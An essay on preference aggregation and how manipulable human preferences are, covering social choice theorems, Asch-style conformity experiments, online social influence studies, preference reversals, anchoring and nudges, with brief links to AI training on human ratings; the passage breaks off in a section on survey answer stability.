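# The manipulability of human preferences and what it means for preference aggregation

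## What is preference aggregation, and what counts as manipulating a preference?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or score. Elections, committees and opinion surveys all do this, as do companies that train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Its formal study, social choice theory, began in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of counting votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the theory its modern form around 1950. Since then, theorists have worked out in great detail what each counting method does with a given set of preferences. Most of them leave aside how people formed those preferences and what happens when someone tries to change them before the count.

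### Five people and a leaking roof

Suppose the five members of a housing cooperative must decide what to do about a leaking roof. They can patch it, re-tile it or replace it, in rising order of cost. Three members rank patching first, re-tiling second and replacement last. The other two, who live on the top floor, rank re-tiling first, replacement second and patching last.

Each of these orderings is a preference, which is a person's ranking of the options. A preference differs from a belief about what is true, such as that a patch will hold for ten years. It also differs from an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of a policy, person or thing. Researchers usually measure attitudes on a survey scale. Theorists call the five rankings together a profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any profile into a collective result. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia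 of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Rᵢ is the ranking of person i, the rule is a function F, and the collective ranking is R = F(R₁, …, Rₙ).

Under majority voting, the members compare the options two at a time. Patching beats both re-tiling and replacement by three votes to two, so they patch the roof. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Patching scores six, re-tiling seven and replacement two, so they re-tile. Under a median rule, the members order the options by cost, each names a favourite, and they choose the middle of the five answers, which is patching. The median rule suits single-peaked preferences, where each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, the median favourite beats every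 other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

The decision about the roof changes from one count to the next even though no member of the cooperative has changed their mind. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a sharper example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count puts C first, ranked pairs puts B first, and instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and recounts, puts A first.

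### What Arrow took as given

Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow imagined three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers cold war to hot war to disarmament, and the third prefers hot war to disarmament to cold war. Different majorities then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, so the collective preference is circular.

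Condorcet knew this. Arrow's contribution was to stop examining rules one by one and ask whether any rule at all could meet a short list of conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, the rule must

- accept every possible profile;
- always return a proper ranking, never a circle;
- rank x above y whenever everybody does;
- settle the order of x and y from people's rankings of x and y alone;
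- have no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five. The Borda count, for instance, breaks the requirement about x and y, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose one of the three members who want a patch changes their ballot to rank replacement second and re-tiling last. Nobody has changed how they rank patching against re-tiling, but re-tiling loses a point and ties with patching at six. If the cooperative breaks ties in favour of the cheaper option, it now patches the roof.

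Preference aggregation starts from a given profile of preferences. Arrow wrote of passing from "a set of known individual tastes" to a social decision, and assumed that each person has a definite ordering of all the alternatives. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this as the normal starting point of the field, in which preferences come from outside the model and the theorist studies only how to combine them. Arrow did allow for preferences to change, and one of his original conditions was that citizens should be able to alter the collective choice "by varying their values". But his framework only compares the outcomes a rule produces from different profiles. It leaves out what caused people's preferences to change, and treats the rule itself as having no effect on them.

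Some theorists do allow preferences to change. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) builds on earlier work by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia about a planner who must choose repeatedly while people's preferences evolve. Theorists of deliberative democracy go further and want discussion to change preferences before the vote. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017), the philosopher Christian List models that discussion as a function from everyone's rankings beforehand to their rankings afterwards. He sets modest conditions for the function. It should accept any combination of rankings, return proper rankings, leave a unanimous group's rankings unchanged, and not make people's earlier views irrelevant to their later ones. People's views on x against y afterwards should also depend only on everyone's views on x against y before. With more than two options, the only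 function that meets all these conditions is the one under which nobody changes their mind about anything.

List warns against reading too much into this, and the last requirement looks too strict. A member may reasonably change her mind about patching versus re-tiling when she learns what her neighbours think of replacement. But if the requirement is dropped, people can misstate their preferences during the discussion to sway the others.

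### Why a ballot changes

Call the member who handed in the altered ballot Ines. There are several reasons why she might have put re-tiling last.

Ines may still prefer patch, then re-tile, then replace, but have lied because she worked out that ranking re-tiling last would get her the patch. Stating a false preference to get a better result is called strategic misreporting. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that every rule that accepts all possible rankings, always names a single winner and can elect at least three different options is either a dictatorship or open to misreporting. "Open to misreporting" means that in at least one profile, some voter can get a result she truly prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone takes this opportunity. To find a false ranking that helps her, a voter needs detailed knowledge of the other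 ballots and sometimes a great deal of computation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice points out. Voting theorists call misreporting "manipulation", which is an awkward word here because Ines hasn't tampered with anyone's mind.

Someone may instead have changed only what Ines says. Suppose the members read their rankings aloud, and a neighbour has made it clear that he will be upset if anyone puts replacement last. Ines moves it up to keep the peace, without changing her mind. Psychologists call it conformity when a person's stated view moves towards a group's. They distinguish public compliance, where she agrees aloud but keeps her own opinion, from private acceptance, where she comes to hold the group's view. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) quotes a medical example of compliance from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy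 King (1986), in which a patient agrees to take a drug because his doctor will be upset otherwise, though he is not convinced that he should.

Or somebody may have changed her preferences. A builder tells her that the beams will need replacing in five years and that any new tiles will have to come off then, so she now sincerely ranks re-tiling last. The builder has changed a belief, and her ranking has changed as a result, but she still wants a dry building at a low price. In other cases the aim itself changes, as when a member comes to care how the roof looks from the street.

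The three ballots are identical, so the rule produces the same result and the cooperative patches the roof in every case. But the cases need very different remedies. Changing the rule can remove the reason to lie. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked, nobody can gain from a false report under median rules. This does not protect against the builder. If he brings one of the three to sincerely favour re-tiling, the median favourite becomes re-tiling, and every ballot is honest. A secret ballot would free Ines from her neighbour's displeasure, but it would not stop the builder either.

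A choice can also misrepresent a person's preferences when no one has manipulated her. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the general difficulty the inversion problem. In its example, a smart pantry records a man eating Doritos whenever they are in reach and infers that he prefers them, but he would rather eat something healthier and is giving in to habit. Fatigue and context can have the same effect. Conitzer and colleagues ask how the judgments people express relate to what they actually prefer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI model to produce answers that people have chosen as better.

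### Persuasion and manipulation

Most people would say it matters whether the builder told the truth about the beams or made the story up. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them instead.

Deception doesn't cover everything that people ordinarily call manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a broader definition. Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A popular version, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates it with hidden influence. This fits misdirection well but fits guilt trips poorly, since the victim of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include far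 too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and a clean shirt at a job interview. Other accounts define manipulation as trickery, which means causing someone to have a faulty belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. This describes what Iago does to Othello, but not a child nagging for a telephone. Accounts based on pressure cover the nagging child and the disapproving doctor, but do not easily fit Iago. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation involves either deception or playing on a person's weakness, which covers the cases but does not explain what they have in common.

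A workable definition, drawing on all of these, is that manipulation changes someone's beliefs or preferences in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment, for instance by deception or hidden pressure. For anyone who runs a survey or a vote, the most important hard case is framing. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate, and has to mention one of them first. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, argue that choosing the frame on purpose cannot be manipulative, since some frame is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation replies that Jones, in a crowded subway car, is bound to bump into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door. The reply seems right about the surgeon's intentions, but an accidental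 frame may influence the patient just as much as a deliberate one.

An aggregation rule cannot make this distinction, because a ballot doesn't record how the voter arrived at it. If the builder invented the beams, the cooperative's decision serves the builder, but the count looks normal. Honest persuasion can also make the result less reliable, because it can make voters' judgments less independent. Condorcet proved that if voters on a yes-or-no question of fact are each more likely to be right than wrong, and judge independently, then a majority is more reliable than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 such voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 instead take their answer from one well-meaning speaker who is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent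 of the time.

### How researchers measure influence

How much this matters depends on how much people's attitudes change. In the usual experiment on AI persuasion, as Simon describes it, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and then compare their attitudes with those of a control group. The control group is necessary because opinions also change with the news, or simply from being asked about a subject. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation.

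Suppose that afterwards the treated group gives a policy an average rating of 56 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the control group gives it 50. The effect is then six points. Researchers also report effects on the share of people who support something, where a rise from 48 to 51 per cent is an effect of three percentage points. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. An average shift of six points might mean that everyone moved by six, or that one person in ten moved by sixty. Votes change only when people switch sides, so the same average shift can change different numbers of votes.

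Studies that use different scales often report shifts in standard deviations instead of points. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If it is 30 points, a six-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations, which readers can compare with a result from a seven-point scale.

In field experiments, many people never receive the treatment meant for them. Suppose a campaign picks half of 20,000 households at random for a visit and finds a fifth of those at home. Later, support is 41 per cent among the households it picked and 40 per cent among the rest, so the effect of being assigned a visit is one percentage point. If an unanswered knock changes nobody's mind, the whole difference comes from the fifth who answered, and the effect on them is one point divided by 0.2, or five points. Comparing only those who answered with the control group would be a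 mistake, because people who open their doors to canvassers differ from people who don't. The one-point effect is more useful to a campaign manager, and the five-point effect is more useful to someone studying how easily people can be persuaded.

The timing of the question also matters, because participants who have just heard an argument may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, which is a form of public compliance. Surveying both groups again some weeks later tests whether the change lasts. If the six-point gap between them has shrunk to two points, a third of the effect remains. However, some people drop out before the follow-up, and those who stay may not be typical.

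These measures make it possible to ask how much people yield to those around them, and whether they sincerely change their minds when they do. We can also ask how far a deliberate persuader, human or machine, can shift people's preferences, and how much of that effect remains in ordinary life. Another question is whether people have a ranking at all before someone asks for it, as Arrow's framework assumes. The answers bear on how easily shifts in opinion change a collective decision, and on what could make that decision more stable. They also bear on which preferences ought to count if other people have influenced all of them, a question that becomes practical once an AI system learns from the same people it influences.

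## How much do people yield to the opinions of those around them?

Ines moved an option up her ballot because she did not want to upset a neighbour. The best-known measurement of how often people yield like this is in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, chose a task with an obvious right answer, so that anyone who agreed with a group's wrong answer was plainly yielding to the group.

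### Lines on a card

Seven to nine male students sit in a classroom for what the experimenter calls a test of visual judgment. Only one of them, seated near the end of the row, is a real subject. The others are confederates, who secretly follow the experimenter's instructions. The experimenter shows them two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three, and the students say aloud, in the order of their seats, which of the three matches the single line in length. The wrong lines are off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people working alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Everyone agrees in the first two rounds. In the third, the confederates all choose the same wrong line, and the subject disagrees. Over 18 rounds the confederates agree on a wrong answer 12 times, and each time the subject has to speak after hearing most of them.

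Asch put 123 students in this position, and they gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, far above 1 per cent. According to Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, 76 per cent of the students yielded at least once, and about 11 per cent did so in ten or more of the 12 rounds. Jetten and Hornsey find it ironic that the experiment became famous as proof of conformity, since the students dissented about twice as often as they conformed. They add that the set-up favoured conformity, because anyone who disagreed risked immediate ridicule, while a wrong answer about a line betrayed no belief that the student cared about.

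In further versions of the experiment, Asch found that the group's unanimity mattered more than its size. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but a majority of 15 had no more effect than a majority of three. A single partner who gave the right answers cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors still fell to 9 per cent when the partner chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Of 27 subjects who had a truthful partner for the first six rounds, 18 never yielded during those rounds, but after the partner joined the majority, subjects yielded about as often as people who had never had a partner.

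Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times, usually finding somewhat less conformity. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. The average error rate was 29 per cent, and individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Those that used live confederates and exactly the same lines as Asch averaged 25 per cent. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was generally higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. In the American experiments, it was higher when the lines were closer in length and lower when the majority came from outside the participant's own group. Nearly all the participants were students, so the averages may not hold for other people.

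Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 subjects at the University of Bern. Each subject sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, of which the confederates got six wrong. The subjects gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, ranging from 10 to 47 per cent depending on the set of lines. Every subject received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and about half, chosen at random, also earned a franc for each correct answer. Those paid for correct answers had an error rate of 25 per cent, and a larger reward might have reduced it further. Tests of intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not clearly predict who would yield.

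### Opinions with no correct answer

Conformity is easy to count in the line experiment because almost nobody would choose the wrong line when answering alone. But a student who agrees with a group that trade unions should have more power may have thought so already. Researchers therefore have to compare people who faced different groups, or people who faced a group with people who answered alone.

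After the line-judging task, Franzen and Mader asked the same subjects five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates answered first and were randomly assigned to all say yes or all say no. Franzen and Mader then compared the answers of subjects who had heard yes with those of subjects who had heard no.

| Question | Subjects saying yes when the group said yes | Subjects saying yes when the group said no | Gap in percentage points |
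|---|---|---|---|
| More power for the federal government? | 27% | 3% | 23 |
| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% | 43 |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% | 38 |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% | 48 |
| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% | 38 |

The average gap is 38 points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38 per cent. On the question about trade unions, for example, 29 per cent of subjects said yes when the group said no, and 28 per cent said no when the group said yes. If nobody deliberately contradicts the group, the remaining 43 per cent would have given whichever answer the group gave.

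But no single group changes the answers of all these people. A group can change only the answers of those who would have disagreed with it on their own. The 38 points are the effect of the groups that said yes plus the effect of the groups that said no, so on average each group moved the answers by 19 points from what people would have said alone. Nobody in Bern answered the questions alone, so we can't tell whether the two effects were equal. In the line experiment, the whole 33 per cent is an effect in one direction, so the close match between 33 and 38 is less meaningful than it looks.

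The effect was still large enough that it could change the result of a vote. On trade unions and on liberties for citizens, most subjects took whichever side the confederates took. On the other three questions, most subjects said no whatever the confederates said.

An older experiment, reported by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield in 1955, did include people who answered alone. The other participants saw false reports of how everyone else had answered. As Franzen and Mader relate, 58 per cent of 50 people under pressure from the false majority agreed that free speech is a privilege that a society may suspend when it feels threatened, compared with 19 per cent of 40 people who answered alone. When everyone else seemed to name "subversive activities" as the country's most important problem, 48 per cent did so too, compared with 12 per cent of those who answered alone. Both gaps come from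 pressure in one direction, and they are twice the Bern average. With so few participants, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 39-point gap on free speech runs from about 21 to 57 points.

Students might also be unusually easy to sway on political questions, which they may not have thought about much. Franzen and Wöhner tested this in *The Limits of Conformity* (2026) with 201 people from the general population of Bern. These participants conformed almost as much as students on fairly neutral statements, but less as the statements became more extreme. They also conformed more when the confederates dressed well and had prestigious jobs than when the confederates dressed simply and had low-status jobs.

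Other experiments also suggest that people conform least on the issues they care about most. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) describes one in which German students conformed more on questions of decency and social convention than on moral questions. In another, on torture, American students with strong moral convictions were better able to resist the majority. Jetten and Hornsey report that people who find themselves in a minority on a social issue that matters to them hardly conform, and that some move further away from the group. If some of the subjects in Bern moved away, the gaps in the table understate how many others followed the group, because the two movements partly cancel out.

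Whether the others are human also seems to matter. Capuano and Chekroun review a 2016 experiment from New Zealand in which 78 people conformed to the answers of other humans but not to those of humanoid robots.

### Do people believe what they say?

A secret ballot can undo public compliance but not private acceptance. In 1980 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that majorities mainly produce compliance, and Bond and Smith think this is well supported, at least when the right answer is as clear as it is in the line experiment. In a version published in 1956, Asch let the subject write down his answers while the others spoke aloud, and conformity fell significantly.

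Asch's interviews suggest that students yielded for a mixture of reasons. Some of those who yielded most had quickly decided that they must be wrong and the group right. Many others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. A few said that they had not wanted to spoil the experiment. All the students who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on their explanations.

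People who conform only to avoid embarrassment in front of the group should conform less when the group can't see their answers. Bond and Smith expected to find this across the experiments they collected, but found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that people privately accepted the group's answers, because only 14 of the 133 experiments hid answers from the group, and in those the experimenter could still see them. Several more recent experiments reviewed by Capuano and Chekroun did find more conformity in public answers than in private ones.

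Paying people for correct answers can help show why they yield. Someone who knows the right answer and yields only to avoid embarrassment should yield less when a correct answer earns money, as the subjects in Bern did. Someone who is unsure may yield more, because the group's answer is useful information and the money is a reason to use it. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment that found both reactions. Ninety people had to identify figures they had seen, in the company of two confederates who gave wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 cut conformity roughly in half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Most political questions are more like the hard task. Franzen and Mader did not ask their subjects' political opinions again in private, so their 38 per cent could be compliance, acceptance or some of each.

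Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tested conformity on a subject about which people had strong feelings. Pennsylvania State University had fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, in 2011, in the scandal over child sexual abuse by one of his former assistants. Each of 34 participants, nearly all of them current students at the university, said aloud whether Paterno should have been fired. Two to four confederates then argued the opposite side in a discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards the participants wrote down their final opinion anonymously, and 13 of them (38 per cent) had changed sides. Only two of another 24 participants (8 per cent) changed sides after reading the same information and a written summary of the arguments.

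This is better evidence of private acceptance than anything in the line experiments, but it has problems. Sixteen of the 58 participants came from a pilot without random assignment. Without them, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. People in the discussion also heard arguments in person and got replies to their objections, so group pressure alone does not explain the 30-point difference.

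Mallinson and Hatemi also compared the ballots with video recordings of the discussions. About 10 per cent of the discussion group gave way in the discussion but kept their original opinion on the ballot. Another 10 per cent changed their opinion on the ballot but not in the discussion, including one participant who told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to admit it to them. A third changed in both, and 47 per cent in neither. These figures are approximate, since they imply that 43 per cent changed on the ballot rather than 38. Many people felt the pressure and resented it. About ten said afterwards that they had felt they must defend their position, and six of those changed their minds anyway.

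A few other experiments had similar results. In the online chat experiment about torture, 170 students conformed more in public than in private, but the majority's influence persisted when the researchers asked for their opinions again afterwards. Capuano and Chekroun also review a mock jury experiment with 241 students, in which changes in how people assessed the evidence explained part of the change in their votes. Mallinson and Hatemi cite work by Levitan and Verhulst in which political attitudes stayed changed after people had faced a unanimous opposing group, even without discussion. So a secret ballot would undo some of a group's influence, but probably not all of it.

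### Songs and comments

People also learn others' opinions from numbers on a screen, such as sales ranks or vote counts. Nobody is watching them, so they have little reason to conform for appearances' sake. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the 48 songs and the bands. The rest entered one of eight separate copies of the market, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. Every copy started with the same songs and no downloads, so if success depended only on the music, the eight charts should have come out much the same.

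The copies of the market came out quite differently. When visitors could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads. The songs that visitors liked best when they saw no counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. The song "Lockdown", by 52metro, was 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but it came first in one copy of the market and 40th in another.

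This may be mostly a change in attention rather than in musical taste. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme et al., 2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. The counts affected which songs people tried, but made little difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it. On this reading, visitors' preferences were fairly robust, but earlier visitors influenced which songs they applied those preferences to. This still distorted the charts, because people didn't download songs they hadn't tried.

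Salganik and Watts then tested what happens when the counts are false, in a new experiment with 12,207 participants (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). They showed some participants an inverted chart, with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but people downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the chart kept leading them to music they didn't like.

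A single false vote can have a similar effect. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a news website whose users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left most alone. The false up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average. Both increases are relative, so if five readers in a hundred would have voted a comment up anyway, between six and seven would do so after a false up-vote.

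The false down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Some of the change came from turnout, since both kinds of false vote led more people to vote. A higher score therefore doesn't show that each reader thought better of the comment, or that later votes were independent judgments of it.

The website's users may have been unusually protective of down-voted comments. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit, a much larger discussion site (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2017). A false up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11 per cent on average but had no effect on comments. A false down-vote lowered the final scores of posts by 5 per cent and comments by 37 per cent, and this time other users did not correct the effect.

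## Do people have stable preferences to report?

Experiments on group pressure compare what people say under pressure with what they say alone, and treat the answer given alone as the person's real view. Arrow similarly assumed that each person has a definite ranking of all the alternatives. Many psychologists think people often have no such ranking until someone asks for it. On this view, people form a ranking while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, and a different question would have led them to a different ranking. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

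In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic thinks that people often form a preference only when asked for it. He compares such preferences to the pitches in a joke about a baseball umpire who says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Nobody doubts that some preferences are stable, such as preferring ten dollars to five, so the dispute is about how many are. Psychologists test whether a preference is stable by asking for it in two ways that should give the same answer.

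### Two bets

The classic test is in Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Consider two bets. The safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. To find what a bet pays on average, multiply each amount by its probability and add up the results:

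- safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students 12 pairs of bets like this and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot.

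Lichtenstein and Slovic give detailed results for six of the twelve pairs of bets, and the other six came out almost the same. In those six, the students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. For 127 of the 173 students, this happened every time they chose the safe bet. Carelessness can't explain it, because careless slips would go in both directions, and students who chose the long shot asked more for the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time. Indifference can't explain it either, because the students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent.

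Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. If they start from $16, their price ends up well above the bet's expected value of $3.94, but if they start from $4, it can't be far off. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more.

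The inconsistency can be expensive. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $6, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The student has lost $2 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

In a further experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each choice and priced each bet three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to think again. They still asked more for the long shot in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In an interview, Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted one student who had chosen a near-certain win of 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 all three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot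 at 500, 650 and 550. Asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." In a Las Vegas casino, 87 per cent of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in one typical pair also put a higher price on the long shot.

As Slovic recounts, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit these results. They listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and so might have led people to behave oddly. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes and made one bet in each pair worth more than the other, and still found many reversals. In the 1990s, researchers eliminated them in experimental markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and faced heavy penalties for being inconsistent. Reversals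 also fell from 41 to 24 per cent when some of the prizes were things like dinners and cinema passes, which are harder to convert directly into a price.

People can learn to be consistent about bets with enough practice and feedback, but voters seldom get either. A committee may therefore favour one project if it asks its members to choose between two, and the other if it asks them what each is worth, even when everyone answers sincerely.

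### Prices from a random number

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could at least calculate what a bet was worth on average. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied how people value things without such a benchmark. They offered business students wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. Each student first said whether they would buy an item at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, so someone whose number ended in 34 considered a price of $34. They then stated the most they would pay for the item.

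The digits affected the students' prices, even though they were effectively random and should have made no difference. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while those in the highest fifth priced it at $27.91. An arbitrary number that pulls an estimate towards itself is called an anchor.

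Once the students had settled on a price for one product, they still priced better or larger ones higher. An economist who saw only those prices would find sensible demand curves and might infer that the students had stable preferences, when only the relative values were stable. A survey on public spending would have the same problem if people knew they wanted more spent on hospitals than on museums but based the amounts on whatever figure they had just heard.

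The effect may be smaller than the wine prices suggest. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), repeated one of the original experiments, in which people say how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a weaker effect, small enough to be due to chance, and argued that economists should be slow to trust a first striking result. To see why, suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real, that an experiment detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time, and that it gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. Out of 1,000 experiments, 80 then give true positives and 45 give false ones, so a single positive result is right only 64 per cent of the time. If an independent team also gets a positive result, the chance that the effect is real rises to 97 per cent.

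Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A result that could be due to chance doesn't show that an effect is absent, and the replication repeated only one of the several experiments in which the original paper had found anchoring. On balance, anchors probably move valuations of unfamiliar things, but the effect shouldn't be expected to be large enough every time to triple what people will pay for wine.

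### Defaults and wording

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent stayed donors. When they had to choose without a default, 79 per cent chose to donate.

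The last figure suggests that most people preferred to donate and that the opt-in default concealed this. Defaults can work because people are lazy, don't pay attention or take the default as a recommendation, and none of these requires them to construct a preference. The effect of defaults is therefore better evidence that recorded choices can differ from what people want than that people have no particular preference.

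Wording effects are harder to explain that way, because people have to give an answer. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These options were the same as the first group's, but only 22 per cent took the certain one.

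Survey researchers have long known about similar effects. In 1940, 54 per cent of Americans with an opinion said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75 per cent said it should not allow them. In the 1980s, at most about a quarter of Americans thought the government spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two thirds thought it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The welfare example is weaker evidence, since people may reasonably take "welfare" to mean particular programmes they dislike.

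Researchers dispute the average size of these effects. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 papers on changes to how choices are presented, including defaults, reminders and clearer information. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. Defaults and other changes to the structure of a choice had larger effects than information did. Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments and researchers leave failed ones unpublished. They judged the bias to be moderate.

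Maximilian Maier and colleagues disagreed in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Small experiments need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals mostly print significant results, small published experiments will show larger effects than big ones. Maier and colleagues used this pattern, and the scarcity of results that narrowly missed significance, to estimate what the missing experiments would have shown. Their corrected average was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

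Maier and colleagues found that effects varied widely, so some nudges could have large effects even if the average is close to zero. An average over defaults, reminders and labels also doesn't describe any one of them well. One way round the missing experiments is to study organisations that keep records of everything they try. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) for two American "nudge units", which test such changes for governments. The units' average trial raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. But few of the units' trials tested defaults, which can have very large effects outside the laboratory. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that 86 per cent of new employees at one American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49 per cent of similar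 employees who had to sign up.

### Political opinions and coin flips

In the 1960s, the American political scientist Philip Converse suspected that many survey answers reflected little real opinion. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

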